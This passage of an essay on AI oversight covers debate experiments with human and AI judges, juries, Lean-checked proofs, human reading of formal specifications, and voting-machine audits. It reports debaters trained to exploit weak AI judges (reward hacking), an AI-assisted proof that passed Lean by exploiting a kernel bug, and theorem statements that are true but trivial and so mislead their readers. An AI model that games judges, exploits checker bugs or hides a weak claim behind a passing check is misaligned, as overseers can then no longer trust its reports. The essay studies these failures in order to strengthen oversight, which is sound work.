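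Debate has done less well when no text was hidden from the judge. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on several kinds of task and found that, on those without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes debate's advantage over consultancy as smaller in such tasks, which included mathematics, coding and logic, than in the experiments with hidden texts. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of that paper's own experiments, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

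None of these experiments tests the theorems. AISI notes that Michael and colleagues did not use cross-examination, and that human debaters can't fully imitate it, because nobody can save a copy of a person's state of mind and question it later.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total and hid no text from the judges. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and lab-grown embryo models, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true statement per pair. For instance, participants had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or lost interest after exploratory research.

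Each person first chose between two general statements about the subject, for example on whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers used the answers to balance the groups, so that about half of each began with a false general belief. The person then chose between the two specific statements and rated her confidence. Next she read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the specific statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn, and then she chose again. Participants had agreed not to look anything up.

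| Arrangement | Right before | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

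The main result is a statistically significant rise in accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%, among the 92 people in the debate group. Nineteen of them changed from a wrong answer to the right one, and four did the opposite. In the consultancy group of 80 people, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 changed away from it, so accuracy did not improve. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 with consultancy and from 58 to 68 with debate. An AI that argues for only one side therefore seems to make people more confident without making them better informed.

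The final accuracy of 57.6% is less impressive than the rise, because someone tossing a coin for each of the 92 questions would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The group started unusually low, which left it more room to improve. Debate and consultancy differed in final accuracy by only about nine points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The better evidence for debate is that far more people corrected a mistake than abandoned a right answer. Even so, only 44% of the people who began with a false general belief chose the right statement after the debate.

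People would have done better on these questions by accepting an AI's answer. AI judges that were not told to hold a particular belief answered the same questions before any debate and were right about 80% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to debate, which is meant to help when an AI might have a reason to mislead. But a company choosing a procedure for ordinary work would have to consider the comparison.

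A further 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carried over, since 58.4% of these people were right, about the same as in the main experiment. But this result was not statistically significant, and the plausible range for the true figure, 49% to 67%, includes the score expected from guessing. The two groups' final scores are close, but the true difference between them could be more than ten points in either direction.

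The experiment has other limits. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. The questions needed specialised knowledge but no long chain of reasoning, and the judges only had to choose between two statements. The researchers also assigned the debaters' positions, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do against an AI that could search for the false claim they were most likely to believe.

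### AI judges

If people are too slow or expensive, a developer could have a weaker AI judge the debates. Carro and colleagues tested eight models in this role across more than 75,000 decisions, with mixed results. When the judges started with no instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop too large to be due to chance.

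The researchers also told some AI judges to hold true or false general beliefs, to imitate the people in the other experiments. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 50.3% to 60.1%, but made little difference to several other models. The instructions may have confused the judges, who had to stay in character but also change their minds if the arguments were good enough.

Debate may help most when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge, which could explain the mixed results. A judge that is nearly as capable has little to learn from the debaters, and one that is much weaker can't follow their arguments. But human judges did benefit, even though the gap was presumably largest for them, so this can't fully explain the results. Carro and colleagues did not vary the gap directly and call the explanation tentative. All of the judges were well behind the best models of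 late 2026.

Debaters can also learn during training what fools a weak AI judge. Carro and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training on debates made models more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the AI judge. Kenton and colleagues, however, found in the same year that training through debate led to less *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward without properly doing the task, than a standard method based on an AI's ratings. Debate seems to make the judge harder to fool, but it doesn't remove the debaters' incentive to fool it.

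### Whether juries help

The best results for people in Carro and colleagues' study came from voting. After a debate, groups of three were right 62.5% of the time by simple majority and 65.3% with votes weighted by each voter's confidence. Both figures were about 19 percentage points higher than before the debate.

The researchers formed these 72 juries afterwards by grouping people who had read the same debate in three of the experiments, then calculated how each group would have voted. Nearly all of the improvement probably came from the debates rather than the voting. In a pool that largely overlaps with these groups, individuals were right about 61% of the time after a debate, while the juries were right 62.5% of the time. A majority of three would have been right about 67% of the time if their errors had been independent, so people who read the same debate seem to have tended to make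 the same mistakes. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the number of correct juries from 45 to 47, which is too small a difference to show that weighting works.

If each judge is right only 57.6% of the time, it would take about 70 independent judges for the majority to be right 90% of the time. Adding judges who are more often wrong than right makes the majority less accurate. In Carro and colleagues' data, the majority verdict was right 83.3% of the time in groups where most members had started with the true general belief, compared with 41.7% in groups where most had started with the false one. A company can't select judges for their true beliefs unless it already knows the answer, but it can try to choose people who are unlikely to share the same false belief, for example from different professions.

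Discussion seems to be a poor substitute for a vote. In the experiment where people talked in groups for three to ten minutes after a debate, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence ended 15 points higher than before the debate. Discussion with two AI models also produced no significant improvement.

Requiring similar AI judges to agree can make a panel less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, while majority judges did so 8% of the time. When the panel had to reach agreement, 54% of minority judges gave way, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven copies, minority judges gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one, 16.5% of the time compared with 8.6%.

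With seven judges drawn from different models, the pattern reversed. Minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Diversity therefore looks more useful than adding judges, since increasing the panel from three to seven made no reliable difference to final accuracy. However, the diverse judges also had different invented personalities, so it is unclear whether the models or the personalities made the difference. Human juries might also behave differently.

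The safest design on this evidence is a small, varied jury whose members vote privately before they talk. Each verdict then takes several people's time, so a jury makes more sense for a few important disputes than for every analysis that reaches the manager.

### Whether judges can learn

Training might correct mistakes that a jury would share, but evidence from other fields on general training in good judgment is discouraging. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that even trained courtroom judges make systematic errors, including in statistical reasoning, and mention checklists and explicit decision criteria as possible remedies. Their participants practised on one debate with immediate feedback before judging the real one, but one practice round is hardly a fair test of training.

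Training in the procedure may work better, as it did for people who read six slides about checking encryption keys. A judge could learn to rule only on the point in dispute, to open the source that a debater quotes, and to give an unanswered objection more weight than a fluent summary. To judge a cross-examination about a circuit, she would only need to learn how to look up a gate and apply its rule. A short course helps less when single steps are harder to judge, because she then needs to know more about the subject.

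AISI asks whether it would help to give less weight to judges whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. A company could identify these judges by planting debates whose answers it already knows, much as it might plant dangerous commands among an agent's prompts.

A judge's confidence is already somewhat useful for predicting whether her verdict is right. In Carro and colleagues' pooled results, verdicts were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when the judge rated her confidence at 85 or higher. A company could accept those high-confidence verdicts and send the other cases to an expert. But only about 28% of verdicts reached that level, so the expert would receive nearly three-quarters of the cases. A quarter of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

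## Machine-checked proofs and the statements people must read

In cross-examination, the judge checks one disputed step because she can't check them all. A computer can check every step if somebody writes the argument in a precise enough language. A *proof assistant* is a program for writing and checking such arguments, and the best-known AI-written proofs of 2026 use one called Lean. A person who relies on the proof can skip the argument but still has to know what it proves.

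### How Lean checks a proof

A simple example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author first defines a number *n* as even if *n* = *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. She then writes the statement: for all *a* and *b*, if *a* and *b* are even, then *a* + *b* is even. The proof has to supply a number that gives *a* + *b* when added to itself. If *a* = *j* + *j* and *b* = *k* + *k*, that number is *j* + *k*, because the rules of addition turn (*j* + *j*) + (*k* + *k*) into (*j* + *k*) + (*j* + *k*). If the author supplied *j* × *k* instead, Lean would reject the proof.

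Lean's *kernel* does this checking. It accepts a step only if the step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions and the theorems it has already accepted. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Subramanian, 2026), describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel will reject a wrong step even if an AI guesses, tries thousands of dead ends or writes a million lines that nobody will read. The material that people must still trust or read is much shorter than the proof.

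| What people rely on | What can go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel | A bug lets a false proof through | Run several kernels by different programmers |
| The axioms | The author assumes something she should have proved | List the axioms and look for any beyond Lean's three standard ones |
| The definitions | A familiar word has an unfamiliar meaning | Read them, or use a library that experts have checked |
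| The statement | It differs from the claim people care about | Read it |

Lean's editor shows two blue ticks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. However, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the ticks appear even if the theorem depends on an earlier one whose proof is unfinished. Users can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean records this as an extra axiom, so listing the axioms a theorem depends on exposes the gap.

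The Lean Language Reference recommends a stricter procedure for proofs that may have been written to mislead, and it counts all unreviewed AI-written proofs among them. Someone first writes the statement, without a proof, in a separate file that the AI can't change. A program called comparator then checks that the AI has proved exactly that statement, with the same definitions and no unexpected axioms, and that every chosen kernel accepts the proof. A non-expert could learn to run this check, but the manual warns that its value depends on whether the statement in the file is the one people intended, which Lean can't determine.

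### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel has failed too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI help, that Lean accepted. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. Another researcher reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after he reported it.

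Many users guard against such bugs by also checking proofs with a second kernel, but the disproof also passed a week-old version of the main alternative, which had an unrelated bug. A second kernel gives little protection against an AI that looks for a proof exploiting bugs in both kernels at once, even if the bugs are unrelated. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the AI had seen a report of the second bug.

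Lean's developers responded with con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but not in the software that turns its code into a running program. A second version in another programming language reduces that risk. The proof also assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked the proof, so relying on con-leche still requires some trust in both.

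Mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Its supervisor, Breitner, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. When several current kernels check a proof, a wrong or misleading theorem statement now seems a more likely problem than a false proof.

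### A true theorem with a misleading statement

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Suppose an AI reports a proof for the numbers from 6 upwards, and the statement reads:

For every even number *n* ≥ 6, there are primes *p* and *q* such that (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0.

In ordinary arithmetic, (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0 means that *p* + *q* = *n*, so this looks like Goldbach's conjecture. But Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtraction on them stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. Although 3 + 3 is only 6, the primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the condition for *n* = 20 and for every larger even number, so the theorem is true but trivial.

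Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, experimented with a statement that uses this trick. All six kernel checks correctly accepted it, and it needed no additional axioms. He then tested 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, and 3 + 3 gave the wrong sum for all of them except 6.

Assumptions that can't all hold cause the same trouble. The rule "If a payment is above £10,000 and below £5,000, the agent asks for approval" is true of an agent that never asks for approval, because no such payment exists. In a real specification, the two conditions might be hundreds of lines apart.

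Some mistakes in a formal statement are discovered when people try to prove it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. An author who writes "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers" has allowed zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody can prove it, and the author will eventually find out why.

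A mistake that makes a statement too strong tends to block the proof, while one that makes it too weak makes the proof easier. Suppose an AI tries to prove 100 statements that are meant to be hard, but mistakes have made five of them trivial. If it proves those five and 20% of the other 95, five of its 24 proofs (21%) will be of the wrong statement, although only 5% of the original statements were faulty.

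### The proofs of 2026

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Anthropic's computer-checked proof fits on two lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody has to read the intermediate theorems or their proofs to know what the agents proved. Anthropic used a comparator to confirm that the final statement matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which human experts check carefully. The proof uses only the three standard axioms.

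Running the check was harder than reading the statement. Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the proof, but his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The company Axiom Math took on a theorem whose statement is much harder to read. A *group* is a collection of operations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite *simple* groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification theorem lists them as some infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the *sporadic groups*, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. The original proof took about 100 mathematicians and 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents that produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.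 The work turned up 34 noteworthy problems and many small errors in the published record, and the agents had to find a way around each one.

To understand the list, a reader has to know that each entry defines the right group. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. That is short compared with the proof, but the definitions include every sporadic group, and most of these groups are not yet in Mathlib. The statement is instead in Tau Ceti, a library that AIs write and maintain, with plans that people direct and review. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups. He writes on Xena that by far the strongest evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's agents managed to prove it.

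The successful proof is good evidence that the list is complete, but weaker evidence that every entry is what its name suggests. If a mistake in a definition had dropped a sporadic group from the list, the theorem would have been false. But a definition so loose that an entry covered extra groups would have made the theorem easier to prove.

Sometimes the Lean code doesn't contain a paper's main claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily conclude that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

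Even when a written proof and its machine-checked version state the same main theorem, their arguments may differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a short proof that contained a wrong factorisation and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT corrected the factorisation and returned a correct Lean proof. A user who took this as confirmation of the original argument would have been mistaken. The paper also reports similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written version requires four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean estimate is weaker because it requires five.

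These differences matter to anyone who plans to reuse a step from the written paper, but not to an overseer who only wants to know whether the final theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Their result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't establish how often an AI would misread an ordinary one.

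Reading the statement once may not be enough either. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes connecting the classification to another large collection of Lean code to prove a further theorem. Guu worries that a change to one library can alter what a definition means while all the code that uses it still passes. He uses the term *semantic debt* for definitions that people build on without checking their meaning. If that debt grows, people could have millions of proved theorems and not know which mathematical claims they can rely on.

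### How well people read specifications

Mathematical theorems have expert readers, but the person who relies on a program may have to understand its *specification*, an exact statement of what a program is supposed to do or a proof is supposed to establish. Engineers often write specifications for robots in *temporal logic*, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Many researchers have described these specifications as easy for people to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, and none had tested them on people.

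The three researchers ran such a test with 62 adults, using a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into a red player. Participants learned the rules and the notation, practised with feedback, and then each judged 30 specifications. A specification was valid only if every plan that satisfied it would win. For each one, participants could answer that it was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed losing plans.

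Suppose a specification requires that a blue player always stay away from red players and eventually reach the flag. The specification is invalid because a player can satisfy it by reaching the flag and staying there, without ever bringing the flag home. A reader could miss this, because it is easy to imagine a winning plan that also satisfies the specification.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%, but answering "valid" every time would score about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

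Participants leaned towards that answer anyway. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Missing a possible loss is an especially serious mistake for an overseer, whose job is to find the specifications that allow something to go wrong.

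Participants more familiar with formal methods, the field that studies such specifications, tended to score higher. But scores varied widely among the thirteen who were familiar with the field, and they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, though the difference was too small to be useful.

The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols each, far fewer than those for most real robots, but the participants were new to the task, had no software to help them and could earn at most $50. Siu and colleagues don't treat 45% as an estimate of how engineers perform at work.

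Studies of trained people have found better results on easier tasks. Siu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer with students on a course about Z, another specification language. The students were right 89% of the time when recognising symbols, 79% when interpreting logical implications, and 63% when interpreting incomplete operations. Rick Vinter's earlier studies of computer scientists trained in Z found that they often fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a specification mentioned familiar things. Years of experience predicted their accuracy better than the kind of training they had.

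In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied the mistakes people make with linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of the logic in the capture-the-flag experiment. Students and researchers who already knew the logic translated English sentences into formulas and formulas into English, and judged whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula. They made many mistakes writing formulas but did well at putting them into English. Common errors included misunderstanding "until" and "finally", and leaving out or adding an "always".

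The word "until" can cause such a mistake. In English, "The agent holds the payment until the manager approves it" suggests that the agent then pays. In the logic, the standard "until" requires only that the manager approve at some point and that the agent hold the payment up to then. The agent could keep holding the payment forever after she approves without breaking the rule.

Siu and colleagues reanalysed the judgments about sequences of events and found that people were mostly right. Judging a sequence was easier than the task in their own study, because people chose between two answers instead of three and considered one sequence instead of every possible plan. People were still worse at recognising when a sequence broke a rule than when it followed one.

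### Translations, examples and test cases

Putting a specification into plain language may not help people check it accurately. Siu and colleagues showed some of the specifications as indented English text and others as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but neither format significantly improved their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. In either format, participants still had to think of every plan that the rules allowed.

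Plain language also brings back the ambiguity that the formal version removed. A translation of the false Goldbach theorem could easily read "every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two primes". An AI translator might make the same mistake as the AI that wrote the statement, especially if both are copies of the same model. A translation is still useful as a first look, because a non-expert can at least notice if the theorem is about the wrong subject.

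Examples spare people some of the work of imagining what a specification allows. Siu and colleagues propose showing people sample plans that satisfy a specification, though they did not test this. A random sample might consist entirely of winning plans, which would strengthen the tendency to answer "valid". It would be better for software to search for a plan that satisfies the rules but loses. A person who sees the blue player stop at the flag can tell that something is missing without understanding any logic. For the payment rule with impossible conditions, software could look for a payment that meets them all and report that there is none.

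Siu and colleagues also suggest showing people several specifications and asking which is valid, since nobody can answer that question by agreeing. The method needs a good set of alternatives, and all of them could be wrong.

A test case can be more useful if someone chooses it to distinguish between two readings of a rule. Suppose the manager's company wants its agent to ask for approval before it spends more than £10,000. The limit could apply to each payment or to each day's total. The manager may not notice this ambiguity, but she can say whether the agent should ask before it sends a supplier a second payment of £6,000 on the same day. If she says yes, the limit can't apply only to single payments. The false Goldbach theorem also fails a test of this kind, because it gives 3 and 3 as two primes that add up to 20.

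To answer such questions, a person needs to know only what she wants, and she judges one plan instead of every possible plan. But someone has to suspect the second reading before choosing a case that exposes it. An AI could propose many readings, but where it shares the assumptions of the person who wrote the rule, it would miss the same ones. The argument for these tests is good, but it rests on examples such as Karazoupis's, not on an experiment that measures how many faulty specifications the tests help people catch.

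### Claims about AI that nobody can yet state exactly

Many of the things people want from AI have no agreed formal statement to read. People can prove exact claims about the software around an AI, and these hold whatever the AI does, but each proof covers less than the claim an overseer has in mind.

| What people want | What someone could prove | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent spends money sensibly | The payment program refuses any payment above £10,000 | The agent makes many small, foolish payments |
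| The AI answers honestly | Every quotation appears word for word in a named database | The AI leaves out the decision that matters most |
| The agent harms nobody | The agent can't run any command on a forbidden list | The agent does harm with permitted commands |

Honesty is hard to define formally because a definition would have to cover what an AI believes and when a true sentence misleads. A definition of harm would have to describe everything the AI's actions might affect and specify which effects are bad. A formal version of "the AI does what its user intends" would need an exact statement of the user's intentions, and the experiments on specifications show that people find it hard to tell whether such a statement is right.

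Even an exact claim depends on a description of the AI's surroundings. One rule in the capture-the-flag experiment was that red players never move, and a plan that wins under that assumption may lose if one does. For a robot in a factory or an agent on the internet, somebody has to decide which assumptions are realistic, and Lean can't check them against the world. Similarly, the auditors of a key transparency log can't tell whether an entry is true.

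The manager's contract contains claims of both kinds. A programmer could write the 90-day notice rule exactly and prove which day is the manager's last to give notice. To formalize "material breach", the programmer would have to assume how a court would weigh the facts or substitute a narrower test, such as five late deliveries in a year.

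## Relying on experts and public institutions

People who rely on a machine-checked proof usually leave its definitions to mathematicians, and they depend on experts for most other technology too. A passenger can't judge whether an aircraft's wing is strong enough, a patient can't assess the trial behind her medicine, and hardly anyone who sends encrypted messages could find a flaw in the cipher. Yet all of them are fairly safe. If people can fly without knowing aerodynamics, it seems unreasonable to expect the manager to learn contract law before she uses a legal AI.

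The best argument against requiring overseers to understand what they approve is that people can reasonably rely on experts, as airline passengers do. Independent experts can inspect an aircraft, and some of them, such as a rival manufacturer or a researcher building a reputation, gain by reporting a fault. If ten experts examine a design and each has an independent 30% chance of noticing a particular flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is only about 3% (0.7¹⁰). A passenger who inspected the aircraft herself would hardly reduce that chance.

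The argument holds only under several conditions, though. Experts must have access to the product and its test results. They also need a reason to report what they find, and an inspector paid by the manufacturer may have a reason not to. Trail of Bits avoids this problem in its work on Signal's key log by taking no payment. Somebody must be able to act on the report, for instance by grounding the aircraft or withdrawing the medicine. The product that people use must match the one that experts examined. Failures must also come to light, which is a weaker safeguard for legal analysis because an error there may never be noticed, while a plane crash is hard to hide.

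AI meets these conditions unevenly. One careful inspection of a medicine serves everyone who takes it, because the pills are all alike. The manager's twelve-page analysis is unique, and no expert will read it unless her company pays one to. Experts can measure how often the AI is wrong, but if they find that it is wrong 2% of the time, she still won't know whether this analysis is one of the errors. The passenger doesn't know whether her flight will crash either, but crashes are so rare that she can ignore the risk.

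### Telling real experts from false ones

The company could hire a lawyer to read the analysis, but choosing an expert also takes some expertise, as Wentworth argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). The essay opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains at length that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

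Wentworth thinks the sketch is too optimistic, because the client in it already has a real expert. A client this confused could easily have hired somebody equally confused, or somebody happy to hide the problems. She wouldn't be able to tell that the work was bad, so she wouldn't know to dismiss the expert and try another.

Better design can remove some of these mistakes. Wentworth mentions an aircraft whose pilots kept confusing the landing gear lever with an identical flap lever, until somebody put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. But whoever designs such a fix has to know which mistakes to prevent, so the client again depends on an expert. He concludes that clients should learn more about the subject themselves, and he expects even incomplete knowledge to help. Just knowing that a later court can overturn a decision would help the manager a good deal, because she could then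 ask whether that had happened.

One reply is that some results are plain to anyone. The first moon landing took an enormous amount of specialised engineering, but people with no training could see that the astronauts had landed and come home. President Kennedy could have offered a prize for a landing without knowing how to build a rocket, because he would have paid only for success.

The reply works when success is obvious and failure does little harm before anyone sees it, but it works less well for hidden defects. A customer can tell that an app is slow, but not that it stores her password unprotected. The manager may find out that her analysis was wrong only when the supplier sues, after she has ended the contract. An AI system that behaves well in every test and badly after release would pose the same problem on a larger scale.

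A review published with Wentworth's essay objects more broadly that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If this were mostly false, someone who had really solved a hard problem would be no better at convincing people than someone with a false solution, and public argument would be nearly useless. The reviewer doubts that this is so, but accepts that people could safely hand this research to an AI only if they moved slowly and had strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

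Wentworth's argument applies most strongly to a client who has to choose an expert alone. Patients are poor judges of doctors, but other doctors are better ones, and licensing lets patients rely on those doctors' judgment. Similarly, the manager can confirm that a lawyer is licensed without assessing any legal reasoning. She then depends on the licensing body, which raises the question of what people should do when they have reason to distrust an institution.

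### Voting machines before a German court

Elections are a good test of relying on experts and public institutions, because the officials who approve the equipment may work for politicians who want to win. In the German parliamentary election of 2005, about two million people voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored the votes electronically and showed or printed the totals at the end of the day. A federal institute had examined sample machines, and the interior ministry had approved them. The ministry refused to publish the test reports, citing the manufacturer's trade secrets.

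After two citizens challenged an election in Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled that the use of voting machines in it had been unconstitutional, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election "reliably and without special expert knowledge". Those steps are casting the vote and determining the result. The court did not order the repeat election that one of the complainants had requested.

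The court reasoned that an election transfers power from the people to parliament, and that the people can have well-founded trust only if they can see for themselves that the transfer was lawful. It also pointed out that one faulty or manipulated program can affect every machine that runs it, whereas fraud with paper ballots takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery.

The judges decided that expert inspection couldn't replace the citizen's own check. Official tests, secure storage and criminal penalties were not enough, even together. Publishing the source code would not help much either, since only specialists could evaluate it and the tests take place long before anyone votes. This conflicts with the argument from aircraft and medicines. The court reasoned that monitoring an election is a task for the citizens themselves, so nobody can do all of it for them, and it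 did not claim that experts are usually wrong.

Under this standard, voters need to understand the procedure and what a passed check means, but not the technology. The court allowed voting machines that also print a paper record, which the voter can inspect before casting her vote and officials can recount later. It also accepted postal voting because it lets more people take part, even though it is harder for the public to monitor.

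The ruling concerns the legitimacy of elections, so it doesn't follow that a company's legal AI must meet the same standard. The argument would be stronger for AI that a government uses to make decisions citizens have a right to contest.

### How many voters notice a changed ballot

A paper record of votes protects voters only if they read it. Many American voters use a *ballot-marking device*, a touchscreen computer that prints their choices on a sheet of paper, which they put into a scanner. A hacked device could show the right choices on its screen and print different ones. A recount would not reveal this, because the paper itself would be wrong. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) point out in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* that paper ballots give no assurance unless they accurately record what voters chose.

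*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) tested how many voters would notice an altered vote on a printed ballot. The researchers set up a mock polling place in two libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and told 241 participants that the study was about the usability of a new voting machine. Each person voted in 13 contests from a recent local ballot, and the machine changed one of those votes on the printout. Some groups also saw a sign, heard a reminder or received a list of candidates to vote for.

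| Help that voters received | People | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker about the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 39.7% | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| A spoken reminder before voting | 30 | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| After printing, a reminder that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92.0% | 16.0% |
| After printing, a question about whether they had reviewed each choice | 31 | 38.7% | 12.9% |
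| A list of candidates and the reminder after printing | 13 | 100% | 38.5% |
| A list of candidates and the question after printing | 21 | 95.2% | 85.7% |

The sign had no measurable effect, and 11 of the 30 people in that group never noticed it. A reminder seems to work better when voters are already holding the printout. Even then, 92% of one group looked at the printout but only 16% reported the error. The largest improvement came from combining the question with a list that people could compare with the printout.

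That last result comes from only 21 people. The researchers also chose the candidates on the list at random, so participants may have checked more carefully because they were following instructions about unfamiliar names. Voters who bring their own lists might behave differently. Of the 44 people who mentioned a discrepancy in the exit survey, five thought they might have caused it themselves.

In *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) ran a mock election with 108 people to measure separately whether voters examine their printed ballots and whether those who do notice that the machine has changed their votes. Only 25 people examined the printout, but 19 of them found at least one change. Of the people who received instructions, 44% examined it, compared with 2% of the others. The detection rate is somewhat inflated because the machine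 had changed 40% of the contests in half of the conditions, which made changes easier to notice.

People can do very well when checking is their whole task. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) told 64 people to find differences between the printout and their votes, and let them keep the list they had voted from. The participants missed three altered contests and raised one false alarm. If the researchers divided people evenly among the conditions, the participants caught nearly 99% of 224 altered contests. They took just under a minute to check five contests and almost four minutes to check 40.

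*Why voters should mark ballots by hand*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), reports that half of the voters at a real polling place didn't inspect their 18-contest ballots, and the others looked at them for an average of 3.9 seconds. Checking 18 contests would take about 100 seconds at the pace of the people who checked 40 contests.

Voters know whom they meant to vote for, and checking a ballot requires no other expertise, so a lack of expertise can't explain why they do it poorly. As with the approval prompts of AI agents, checks that people are able to make often fail because people are trying to do something else.

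### How an audit reduces the need for vigilance

A few complaints about altered ballots could prompt an investigation, so not every voter has to notice an alteration. Bernhard and colleagues calculated how many complaints officials could expect if an attacker tried to reverse a 1% margin in an election with 1,000 voters at each polling place. To succeed, the attacker needs an average of five altered votes per polling place to go uncorrected. If voters catch 6.6% of the errors, the attacker must misprint 5.4 ballots per polling place, and officials receive about one complaint for every three polling places. If voters catch 80%, the attacker must misprint 25 ballots per polling place, and each polling place receives about 20 complaints.

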